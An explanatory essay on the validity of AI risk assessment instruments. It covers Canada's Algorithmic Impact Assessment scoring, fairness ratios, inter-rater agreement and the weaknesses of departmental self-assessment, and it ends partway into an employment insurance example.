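# Validity of the metrics built into AI risk assessment instruments

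## What AI risk instruments are and what it means for a score to be valid

An AI risk assessment instrument is a questionnaire, toolkit, audit or test procedure that turns information about an AI system into a score or a category. Governments use these instruments to decide which legal duties apply to a system, and AI developers use them to decide what safeguards a new model needs. These decisions make sense only if the result reflects what matters, such as the harm a system could do or the fairness of its decisions. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have worked on this problem for decades under the name of validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score.

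### Three families of instrument

Impact questionnaires gather answers from the people responsible for a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026) is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (the steps a department has taken to manage the risks). Departments must complete it for any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). The weighted answers produce a score that places the project at one of four impact levels, from I (little to no impact) to IV (very high impact). Higher levels bring stricter requirements for peer review and for human involvement in decisions. The regulator infers that a Level III system could do more harm than a Level II system and therefore warrants stronger safeguards.

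Fairness metrics use data on what a system did. Suppose that software for screening job applications passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US enforcement guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact in employee selection. An enforcement agency would infer from the ratio of 0.70 that the software may be putting women at an unjustified disadvantage and that the employer's procedure needs a closer look. New York City requires independent bias audits of AI in hiring and promotion, with public results. The city's law gives no threshold for compliance, as *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) points out, so readers of an audit have to draw their own inference from the ratio.

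Legislators and developers also sort frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, into risk tiers, each with its own safeguards or legal duties. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. When the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, it set such a threshold at 10²⁵ operations and presumed that general-purpose models above it had capabilities high enough to pose "systemic risk". A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, gives the example of a system that could substantially help malicious users conduct cyberattacks.

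With a compute threshold, the regulator infers capability from the size of the training run, and potential for serious harm from capability. A capability test measures capability, but the regulator must still infer the potential for harm. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this second inference with misinformation. A test can show that a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who uses the model and how the product labels its output, and the effect on public knowledge also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers.

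### Constructs, proxies and reliability

A construct, such as risk or fairness, is something that a score represents but nobody can observe directly. A metric is a rule for computing a number from data or answers. Piorkowski and colleagues mention refrigerators, whose energy use US law caps in kilowatt-hours per year. An inspector can measure that use with a meter. No meter exists for the risk of an AI system, so assessors rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the construct.

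Using a proxy to measure something requires assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives the example of a researcher who measures socioeconomic status by income. In the simplest version, the researcher assumes that status equals income and that recorded income equals true income. The first assumption fails for a wealthy artist who earns little. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, as Human Rights Watch documented. The system added up the wages paid into a claimant's account in a rolling one-month window, so a worker on £1,000 a month, paid on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit.

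If the window moves by a few days, the same worker's measured income changes. This is a failure of reliability, which *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes as the consistency of observed scores over replications of a measurement procedure. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on replication over time. One of their cases is a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whose score on a statistical measure of teacher effectiveness rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a single year. They set aside agreement between human raters as less relevant to quantitative methods, but it is relevant to a questionnaire like Canada's because officials supply the answers. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of professional standards from the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two partner bodies, treats variation among qualified raters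 as a source of error. By that reasoning, if two competent teams assign different impact levels to the same unchanged system, the difference is error.

Consistency is not enough, however. Take a tape measure that has lost its first two centimetres. Jacobs and Wallach write a reading of a person's height as

*ĥ = h + ε*

where *ĥ* is the reading, *h* the true height and *ε* the error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings converges on the true height. The damaged tape adds two centimetres to every reading, so repetition does not help. Ten people can measure the same person, agree on the result, and all be wrong.

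Something similar happened in US healthcare, where providers wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest care needs in programmes with extra resources, but many of the models they used predicted care costs instead. Two equally ill patients can have very different costs if one of them has poor access to care. A cost model can give each patient the same score on every run and still rank the one with less access too low. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach draw on, found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs did not have comparable health.

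### Validity as a judgement about interpretation and use

The modern discussion of validity starts with *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which grew out of an American Psychological Association committee and describes four types of validation. For predictive validity, an investigator compares test scores with a later outcome, and for concurrent validity, with something observable at about the same time. For content validity, the investigator defines a universe of relevant items and shows that the test samples it properly. Construct validity applies when no outcome or universe of items is an entirely adequate definition of the quality being measured.

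Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a hypothetical test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl add that the scores correlate 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation and count against ambition, though no single correlation is conclusive.

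AI risk, like anxiety, has few universally accepted metrics, and expert opinion, the obvious substitute, may be no better than the instrument being examined. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this problem with a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test's agreement with such a rating would prove little. They were not pessimistic, however. People first accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, and the readings then proved so much more regular than that sense that the thermometer replaced it as the better measure. A risk metric could in principle gain acceptance in the same way, but only if later evidence supports it.

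*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restates a position from 1989 that combines the separate types of validity into one. Validity in this account is an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions that follow from it, and is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". Messick also used the word "score" very broadly, to include summaries from questionnaires and measurements of objects and institutions as well as of people. The theory therefore applies unchanged to a government questionnaire about software.

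The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* adopt the same position. Their chapter *Validity* rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" and asks for evidence for each intended interpretation. In its example, a school district tests children for kindergarten readiness and turns away those with low scores. If high scorers go on to do better at key kindergarten tasks, the scores are sound as predictions. But this would not show that the policy brings the greatest benefit to children, as the district might also claim, because the low scorers may be the ones who would gain most from kindergarten. The Standards are now being revised. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee, and AERA and NCME, a council of measurement specialists, have since sought their members' views.

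An impact ratio of 0.70 shows that two selection rates differ, but not why. *Validity* gives the example of an employment test that leads to different hiring rates for different groups. If the whole difference comes from skills the job requires, the difference alone is not evidence against the test. If it comes from, for example, a sophisticated reading test for a job that needs only minimal literacy, it is not valid to interpret the scores as predictions of job performance. An investigator has to find the source of the difference before saying which case applies.

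Both Messick and the Standards prefer to speak of aspects of validity, or kinds of evidence, rather than of separate validities. The older labels remain useful shorthand for what an AI instrument has to show:

- Content validity concerns whether the parts of an instrument cover everything that belongs to the construct and nothing that does not.
- Construct validity concerns whether scores behave as they should if they reflected the construct. In Messick's usage it takes in all the other kinds.
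- Predictive validity concerns whether scores go with the outcomes they are supposed to foretell, such as later harm.
- Consequential validity concerns whether the effects of using a score fit the purpose of using it. Specialists disagree about whether this belongs under validity at all.

### Missing parts and irrelevant parts

Messick named two basic threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that an assessment leaves out part of the construct. For example, an anxiety test that records only physical reactions misses what people think and feel. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. A mathematics test with long written problems partly measures reading, so it gives weak readers scores that are too low. Scores can also be too high, for instance when some pupils already know the passage in a comprehension test. An AI model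 trained on the test questions would have the same advantage.

Both faults appear in tests of AI systems. In their 2023 survey, Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping. Sixty covered only text, and the set largely left out traits such as age, religion, disability and social class, which is underrepresentation. The survey also describes a stereotyping test for language models that counted associations between pairs of words, including harmless pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". A model could get a worse score for a factual association, which is irrelevant variance.

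A single instrument can have both faults, and fixing one may make the other worse. Adding questions to a risk questionnaire fills gaps in coverage, but each new question can also introduce something irrelevant, such as how thoroughly a department keeps its paperwork. It isn't always obvious what counts as irrelevant. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of the broader "mathematical power" that US teachers had adopted as a goal. Similarly, the designers of a risk score have to define "risk" before anyone can tell what the score leaves out.

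### Measurement theory for computational systems

Jacobs and Wallach brought this body of theory to computer science. They argued that many well-known harms from algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it, and that developers miss the mismatch because they treat the two as the same. Checking a model's predictions on fresh data does not expose the problem, because the healthcare model could predict costs very well and still be a poor guide to need. Jacobs and Wallach instead propose testing the assumptions behind a measure with seven kinds of evidence.

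| Kind of evidence | Question | Example from Jacobs and Wallach |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Income puts a chief executive and a barista at different levels of social status, as one would expect |
| Content | Does the measure capture the construct fully, and only the construct? | Arrest records omit crimes that led to no arrest and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other, well-validated measures of the construct? | A teacher received a low effectiveness score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
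| Discriminant | Do the scores pick up some other construct? | A measure of social status that correlated perfectly with gender would be suspect |
| Predictive | Do the scores go with related facts that the measure itself leaves out? | Height should tell something about weight |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores support substantive theories about the construct? | Low social status should go with worse health |
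| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Teachers facing effectiveness scores began to "teach to the test" |

The predictive row covers more than the everyday sense of "predictive", since the related fact need not lie in the future. Convergent evidence can mislead. Two tools that estimate the risk of reoffending will tend to agree if both treat arrests as crimes, and their agreement hides the shared flaw. Two AI risk questionnaires that borrow each other's questions would mislead in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach also stress that validity is a matter of degree, so an agency cannot complete the list once and declare its instrument valid.

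Fairness is also hard to measure because people disagree about what it is. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 fairness metrics. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over which metric to use are about values, because some people care most about equal treatment of similar individuals and others about equal treatment of groups. More data cannot resolve these disputes, but an agency can state which understanding of fairness its metric is based on, so that the people affected can object to that choice.

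In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that current approaches to risk assessment for general-purpose AI models "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision". Benchmarks and audits often have weak internal validity because they measure quirks of test-taking instead of real capability. Their external validity is often weak too, so results carry over poorly to actual use. Construct validity is most visibly weak for abstract qualities such as deception or a tendency to seek power. The document is a list of research priorities, not a systematic review, and researchers who want more work on measurement have some reason to stress its shortcomings. But the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, writing in their individual capacities, whose employers rely on such tests for their own release decisions.

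Song and colleagues add that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins around capability thresholds. A developer with imprecise tests has to set its threshold well below the capability it is worried about, or accept that it will put some models in the wrong tier.

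## The questions in impact questionnaires and the answers they get

An impact questionnaire can go wrong before anyone scores it. The questions may omit a harm the system could cause, which is a failure of content validity. Two competent teams may answer the same questions differently, which is a failure of reliability. Respondents may also have reasons to prefer a low score.

### What the questionnaires cover

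Test developers often ask a panel of experts whether a test's items cover what it is meant to measure. A quicker check is to compare questionnaires written for the same purpose, since a harm covered in only one may indicate a gap in the others. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, compared three questionnaires: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a form from the US CIO Council (a body of federal chief information officers), and Microsoft's template for its own product teams.

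Of the 65 risk questions in the Canadian form, 20 are about impact and 16 about data. The questions' wording appears in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Officials rate how a decision could affect people's rights or freedoms; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health; their economic interests; and ecosystems. Each rating has four options, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Further questions cover how long the effects last, whether they are reversible, and which clients would suffer most.

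When Johnson and Heidari studied the US form in 2023, it was still a test version, and agencies did not have to use it. It had sections on rights, health, the environment and the economy, and it was the only one of the three forms with a question about children under 18. Johnson and Heidari found it less thorough than the Canadian form on a system's social setting and on mitigation.

Microsoft's template consists mostly of blank tables. The team describes each intended use of its product, then lists the stakeholders for that use and how they could benefit or suffer. Later sections cover misuse and the consequences of failure. Johnson and Heidari's outline of the template mentions no prompt about the environment or the economy, though a team can still add these to the tables if someone thinks of them.

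| | Canada (2025 wording) | US CIO Council (2023) | Microsoft (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | Federal departments that plan to automate decisions | US federal agencies, voluntarily | Product teams |
| Type of answer | Mostly fixed options, which produce a score | Fixed options and free text, no score | Mostly free text, no score |
| Subjects with their own prompt | Rights, equality and privacy, health, economic interests, ecosystems, barriers for disabled people | Rights, health, environment, economy, children | Harms to each stakeholder, stereotyping, misuse, system failure |
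| Likely gaps | Children as a group, stereotyping, the effects of waiting for a decision | Wider social setting | Environment, economy |

The gap about waiting has already mattered at Canada's immigration department, IRCC, which uses software to sort applications for temporary resident visas by complexity. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's published assessment, which put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department argued that the software only triages applications, automates only favourable findings and follows immigration law.

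Das and colleagues then read what applicants wrote on Reddit. One poster reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Others needed a quick answer, for example because a job offer had a deadline or because the poster was pregnant and wanted her parents' help. These posts are weak evidence about the software itself. Only about 5% of some 3,200 posts concerned this type of visa, and the people who post may be unusually unhappy. The posts also don't show that the software lengthened anyone's wait, and it may have shortened the wait for many applicants.

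Delay can do serious harm, but the Canadian form has no obvious place to record it. The impact ratings concern the effects of "the decision", whereas a triage system mainly affects when the decision comes. A department could mention waiting under the question about which clients would suffer most, but the form doesn't prompt it to. Slow service does appear elsewhere in the form as a reason to automate, listed among the consequences of not deploying the system.

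Some questions also combine harms that can occur separately. A single rating covers equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, so an official who expects serious effects on privacy and none on dignity has to choose one level for both. The wording also doesn't define the difference between a moderate impact and a high one. The official has to justify the rating in a text box, which at least gives a reviewer something to check. In the visa assessment, though, Das and colleagues counted only nine long explanations among the 65 risk questions that called for one.

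The Canadian form has improved since a student in Johnson and Heidari's study complained that it had no question about accessibility or about which groups a system could harm disproportionately. The 2025 wording includes questions on barriers for disabled people and on how well the system performs for clients of different ages, races and genders. The form now has 106 questions, up from 85 in an earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.

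Even a comprehensive questionnaire is useful only if agencies complete it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register of AI systems that the Canadian government published in November 2025. Few entries mention a completed impact assessment. The paper also cites a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment. These findings do not measure compliance, because many government tools make no decisions about clients and may not need an assessment. About 86% of the systems on the register are for use by government employees.

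The register omits Chinook, a tool that IRCC has used since 2018 to condense visa files so that officers can work through them faster. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers who rely on its summaries give generic reasons for refusal. IRCC says that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and that it makes no decisions. Whether a system gets any scrutiny can depend on how it is defined.

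The published assessments are also an uneven sample. Kaye, in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 of them in August 2024, on systems ranging from air-cargo screening to the recalculation of employment insurance claims. Nearly half came from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), so researchers who study them will learn more about how the form works for immigration than for policing or health.

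### How the questions shape the answers

A gap in a questionnaire would matter less if respondents thought of the missing harms themselves. Johnson and Heidari tested this in a small study of 38 students on a university AI ethics course. In an 80-minute online class in March 2023, the students worked in teams of three or four. Each team had someone playing a machine-learning scientist, someone playing a product manager and at least one person representing users.

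Each team filled in one of the three forms for one of two imagined products, both lifelike video chatbots. One held any kind of conversation the user wanted, and the other conducted first-round job interviews. Before and after the exercise, every student listed the three issues the developers most needed to address and picked the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness, safety or privacy.

Half of the students changed their choice of value, and their new concerns tended to match the form they had used. Five students with Microsoft's template listed stereotyping afterwards, and no student with another form did. Several students with the US form became concerned about children. Microsoft's template had a prompt about stereotyping, and the US form had one about children.

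Before they saw any form, the students had listed deepfakes, biased data and job candidates who might cheat the chatbot. The questions still influenced what they put at the top of their lists. This suggests that an assessment can miss a harm because the form leaves it out, even when respondents are capable of seeing it. The forms also did some good. After the exercise, students raised job losses and the need for audit trails, which nobody had listed before, and more of them proposed ways to reduce a harm as well as naming it.

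The study has several limits:

- Johnson and Heidari ran no tests of statistical significance, and the groups were tiny. Average concern about generative AI, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.42 among students with the US form and by 0.08 among those with the Canadian one. With 12 students in each group, that is a rise of five points in total against a rise of one.
- No group discussed its product without a form. Some of the change may therefore come from an hour of conversation with classmates.
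- Students in a team heard each other's ideas. The five who mentioned stereotyping may reflect the conversations of only two teams.
- Students have neither the expertise of officials nor any stake in the result. They also worked from a one-paragraph description of the product.

The match between concerns and forms is stronger evidence that the forms shaped people's concerns than the changes in average ratings are, because discussion alone would not have produced a different new concern for each form. The finding still needs to be tested in a larger study with people who do this work.

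The students' complaints are also relevant to reliability. One student who used Microsoft's template wrote that terms such as safety and reliability had no clear definition, so the AI impact assessments (AIIAs) "could vary a lot depending on who fills out the AIIA and when". Another had to choose a single role for humans in the system from fixed options, although the product might involve several. The Canadian form fitted the general-purpose chatbot especially badly, because it has questions about a specific end use and the product had none. Two teams could therefore assume different uses and reach different but reasonable answers.

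Many students also lacked the information to answer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. It is not cautious for questions about risk, since a department that has never checked whether fraudsters could exploit its system gets the same score as one that has checked and ruled it out.

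Departments first complete the form at the start of the design phase, when they know least about the system. They must complete it again before the system goes into production, which should correct early guesses, but only if someone has found out the answers in the meantime.

### Whether assessors agree

Counting how often two raters give the same answer is a poor way to measure agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, as is likely when raters judge whether systems are high-risk. If two raters assess the same 100 systems and each calls 8 of them high-risk, but they agree on only 2 of those, they still give the same answer for 88 systems, because neither rater calls 86 of them high-risk.

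| | Second rater: high-risk | Second rater: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: high-risk | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| First rater: not high-risk | 6 | 86 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The raters agree on 88 of the 100 systems, but neither rater considered 86 of those high-risk. They disagree on 12 of the 14 systems that at least one of them considered high-risk, so the outcome for those 12 depends on who did the rating.

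Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of agreement and *pₑ* is the share to expect if each rater handed out the same number of "high-risk" labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, two random raters would both say "high-risk" for 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of the systems and both say "not high-risk" for 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464. So *pₑ* is 0.8528, and

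*κ = (0.88 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) ≈ 0.18*

If each rater had called half of the systems high-risk, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. For scales with more than two levels, such as Canada's four impact levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. With linear weights, a disagreement between Level II and Level III counts a third as much as one between Level I and Level IV.

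A real case closely resembles the example. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposed that institutions use a language model to score the advice that other AI systems give to professionals. In a trial run, a Gemini model scored 57 treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written one plan per patient. The Gemini model graded each plan as high, medium or low risk, based on how much harm would follow if the plan were wrong. It also graded how well the plan followed clinical guidelines, which Tempest-Walters calls policy alignment, and how well the evidence supported the plan. The model then repeated all the grading under identical settings.

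| Score | Same answer in both runs | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alignment | 84% | 0.79 |
| Support from evidence | 81% | 0.74 |
| Risk level | 88% | 0.16 |

Risk level had the highest raw agreement of the three and by far the lowest kappa. Tempest-Walters explains that 52 of the 57 plans fell into the high-risk category, which left little variation for the model to reproduce. Kappa can be low in such cases even when raw agreement is high, which is a good reason to report both, but this doesn't make the risk scores dependable. If the model used only two of its three levels, the published figures fit one run putting five plans below the top level and the other putting four there, with only one plan in both groups. The model was consistent on typical plans but nearly useless for picking out the exceptions. With so few exceptions, though, a couple of different answers would have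 changed the kappa considerably.

Agreement was also low on the harms of AI products. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that warns people about possible harms while they write prompts for a new application. It shows them news reports of related incidents and an editable list, generated by a language model, of possible uses, affected people and harms. The researchers tried it with 42 people who build such prototypes. Agreement on ratings of the harms was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

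Tempest-Walters would require a weighted kappa of at least 0.61 between the model and human experts before an institution relies on the model's scores. The risk figures from both studies are far below that, but neither is direct evidence about an official questionnaire, because neither study had two teams of officials complete the same government form for the same system. Tempest-Walters compared a model with itself, which measures repeatability, not agreement between two assessors, and the model was grading medical advice. The Farsight ratings concerned individual harms from early prototypes.

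Agreement on the Canadian form could well be higher. Many of its questions are factual, such as whether a system uses personal information or who collected the data, and informed officials should usually give the same answer. The impact ratings are more likely to be unreliable, because deciding whether an effect on someone's rights is "moderate" or "high" requires a judgement about severity, much like the ones on which raters in the Farsight study could hardly agree.

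Both teams in such a comparison would also need the same facts about the system. Otherwise a low kappa might only mean that one team had better documentation.

### Self-assessment

In Canada, the department that wants a system also answers the questions about it. A higher impact level brings stricter requirements, so officials have a reason to choose the milder of two defensible answers. The online form calculates the score as they answer, so a department could try different answers until it reached a lower level. One student in Johnson and Heidari's class wanted to return to a finished draft and "see what alternative choices would result in a lower score", but this was because the student found the scoring confusing and wanted to understand it.

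Microsoft's process has a similar weak point. Under the company's Responsible AI Standard, a product team answers prompts to determine whether its system meets the definition of a "sensitive use". If it does, the team must report the system to the Office of Responsible AI, which may impose further requirements. A team that wrongly concludes that its system does not meet the definition would not report it.

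In 2023, the US form had no review process and stored answers only on the respondent's own computer. More recent federal policy emphasizes speed. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), directs agencies to let their heads delegate risk acceptance to officials throughout the agency. Some of those officials may work close to the projects whose risks they accept.

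Departments that all lean towards the milder answer would agree with each other, so kappa could be high despite this kind of bias. Departments can also be lenient when they answer questions about mitigation. One student noticed that the questions on the Canadian form were mostly about whether a procedure existed. An in-house procedure counted, and the form did not specify what it had to contain.

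Canadian departments also face pressure not to understate risk. They must publish their final results under the name of a responsible senior official, and they should be ready to supply documents that support their answers. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance and helps departments interpret the questions. An incentive to understate risk does not prove that anyone does so. Neither the visa study nor the register study compared a department's answers with those of an independent assessor, so neither establishes whether the answers are biased or by how much.

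### What reviewers and mixed teams can add

Peer review is the most direct remedy if reviewers check the answers that matter. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the visa triage system. According to Das and colleagues' visa study, the review concentrated on the modelling and covered how the department had trained and tested its decision tree, how it handled the small number of refusals in the data, and how often it should retrain the model. The reviewers praised the documentation and suggested trying more complex techniques. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

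This was a useful check on whether the software worked as intended, but it did little to test how officers make decisions or whether "little to no impact" was the right rating for applicants' rights. A reviewer would need to know about immigration law and applicants' circumstances, not just decision trees, to question that rating.

The Canadian arrangement is also partly circular, because the type of peer review a system needs depends on its impact level, which depends on the department's own answers. A department that underestimates the risk may therefore get a lighter review, so the systems with the most serious errors in their assessments could be the least likely to have them corrected.

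Mixed teams may catch some errors earlier. The Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in everything the form covers, from business processes to data. The instructions in New Zealand's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire*, published by data.govt.nz, also call for "diverse and multi-disciplinary input" from an early stage. Kaye interviewed Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, two of the officials who run the Canadian process. They said that IT departments had often handled the early assessments, and Deshaies doubted that technical experts without a background in law or human rights were equipped for the task. Hall thought that IRCC's assessments had improved since it involved more disciplines.

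These officials have seen more of the assessments than almost anyone else, but they also manage the process they are judging. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though not strongly. In Johnson and Heidari's class, students with technical training struggled with the legal terms. While designing Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts for AI applications. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about possible harms at that stage, compared with none of the other six.

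AI can supply some of the missing ideas, but it may not make up for missing expertise. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people worked in teams, some with AI assistance and some without. The assistance improved the quality of the assessments for a chatbot companion but brought little improvement for a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients. They suggest that current AI may be of limited help where deep expertise matters. They did not compare teams with individuals, so their results don't show how much a mixed team adds.

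If many departments drafted their answers with the same language model, they would also share whatever it tends to overlook.

People outside the government can notice things that neither the department nor its reviewers know about. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), an early proposal for such assessments, proposed combining an agency's self-assessment with public notice, a comment period and a further period in which people could challenge the agency. Under this process, visa applicants could have raised the burden of waiting before the department settled its answers. The department did consult academics, immigration lawyers and the federal privacy commissioner.

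Outsiders also need enough detail to find fault with an answer. IRCC's assessments are the immigration lawyer William Tao's main public source of information about the systems that process his clients' applications. Tao and other lawyers had asked for the department's supporting analyses of gender and other characteristics, with little success. When IRCC published one, for a system that handles work permits for young people, the lawyers learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants.

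## How answers are added up into a risk level

Each answer in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is worth a fixed number of points. When a department completes the assessment, the online form adds up the points and converts the total into an impact level. Each point value reflects a judgement about how much one fact about a system matters compared with the others. If those judgements are poor, a department could answer every question accurately and still be assigned the wrong level.

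### The scoring rules

The 65 risk questions fall into six areas. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets a maximum for each area, and in the May 2026 version these add up to 169 points.

| Area | What it covers | Questions | Maximum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, groups served | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
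| Algorithm | Secrecy, explainability, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | Type of government decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | Severity, duration and reversibility of effects | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security classification | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The total is the raw impact score. The 41 mitigation questions produce a separate score with a maximum of 77, up from 75 in October 2025. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its raw impact score is reduced by 15%; otherwise the score is unchanged. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the risk level.

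| Level | Percentage | Raw points without the deduction | Raw points with the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0 to 25% | 0–42 | 0–49 |
| II, moderate impact | 26 to 50% | 44–84 | 52–99 |
| III, high impact | 51 to 75% | 87–126 | 102–149 |
| IV, very high impact | 76 to 100% | 129–169 | 152–169 |

Because the bands use whole percentages, a few totals fall between them. For example, a raw score of 43 is 25.4% of the maximum, which is above Level I but below Level II. The published bands don't show whether the form rounds such scores up or down.

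Secretariat officials set the point values by judgement. Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that they considered each question's significance relative to the other questions. The values are public in the tool's code, Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*. The introduction to the code explains that each answer's label ends in its weight, so an answer labelled "item1-3" adds three points. It gives no reasons for the weights.

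### What the maxima allow

A system with the maximum points for decision and impact and none in the other four areas would score 8 + 52 = 60, or 35.5% of the overall maximum, which puts it at Level II. A system with no points for decision or impact and the maximum in the other four areas would score 109, or 64.5%, which puts it at Level III. Data, system and algorithm alone can contribute 87 points, just enough for Level III.

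A system also cannot reach Level IV without points for its data. Full marks in every other area give 114 points, or 67.5%, which is 15 points short of Level IV. A system whose decisions did serious and permanent harm could therefore miss the top level because it used simple, non-personal records that the department had collected itself.

No real system would match these limiting cases exactly. Some questions give points even for the mildest answer, so a score of zero for impact is probably impossible. The names of the areas also describe their contents only roughly. In the Government of Canada's 2025 wording, the system questions include a rating of environmental effects, and the data questions cover bias in the training data. Even so, a system with the maximum score for decision and impact needs 27 more points from the other areas to reach Level III and 69 more to reach Level IV.

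A system is especially unlikely to get full marks for the decision. The only scored question there lists eight categories, such as immigration, licensing and law enforcement, and officials tick all that apply. The maximum is eight points, so each category seems to be worth one. A system that helps decide whom to investigate for a crime would then get one point, the same as one that issues commercial fishing licences. With full marks for impact, the policing system would have 53 points from the two areas, or 31.4% of the maximum.

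The mitigation deduction creates a sharp cut-off. Suppose a system has a raw score of 88, which is 52.1% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79.2%), the department gets no deduction. With 62 points (80.5%), the score falls to 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, or 44.3%, and the system moves to Level II, so one more mitigation point lowers the score by 13.2 points. The deduction moves any raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II. It also moves raw scores between 129 and 149 from Level IV to Level III, and these are just over half of the raw scores in Level IV.

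The rule that unknown answers get the lowest score can also change the level. Suppose officials know the answers to questions worth up to 120 points and score 72 on those, or 60%. If the unknown answers add nothing, the official result is 72 of 169, or 42.6%, which puts the system at Level II. If the unknown answers all had the highest scores, the total would be 121, or 71.6%, which would put it at Level III. A range of 43% to 72% would reflect the department's knowledge more accurately than a single figure. The 2025 wording offers "unsure" or "unknown" as an answer to a few questions, including whether the training data are representative, so readers can at least see when the department doesn't know the answer to those.

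### The employment insurance assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the points add up in practice for a project called "Machine Learning Workload". When new information arrives about an employment insurance claim, the department recalculates the benefit. The department has generated about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The project's new model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases with no predicted change and assign officers to the others first.

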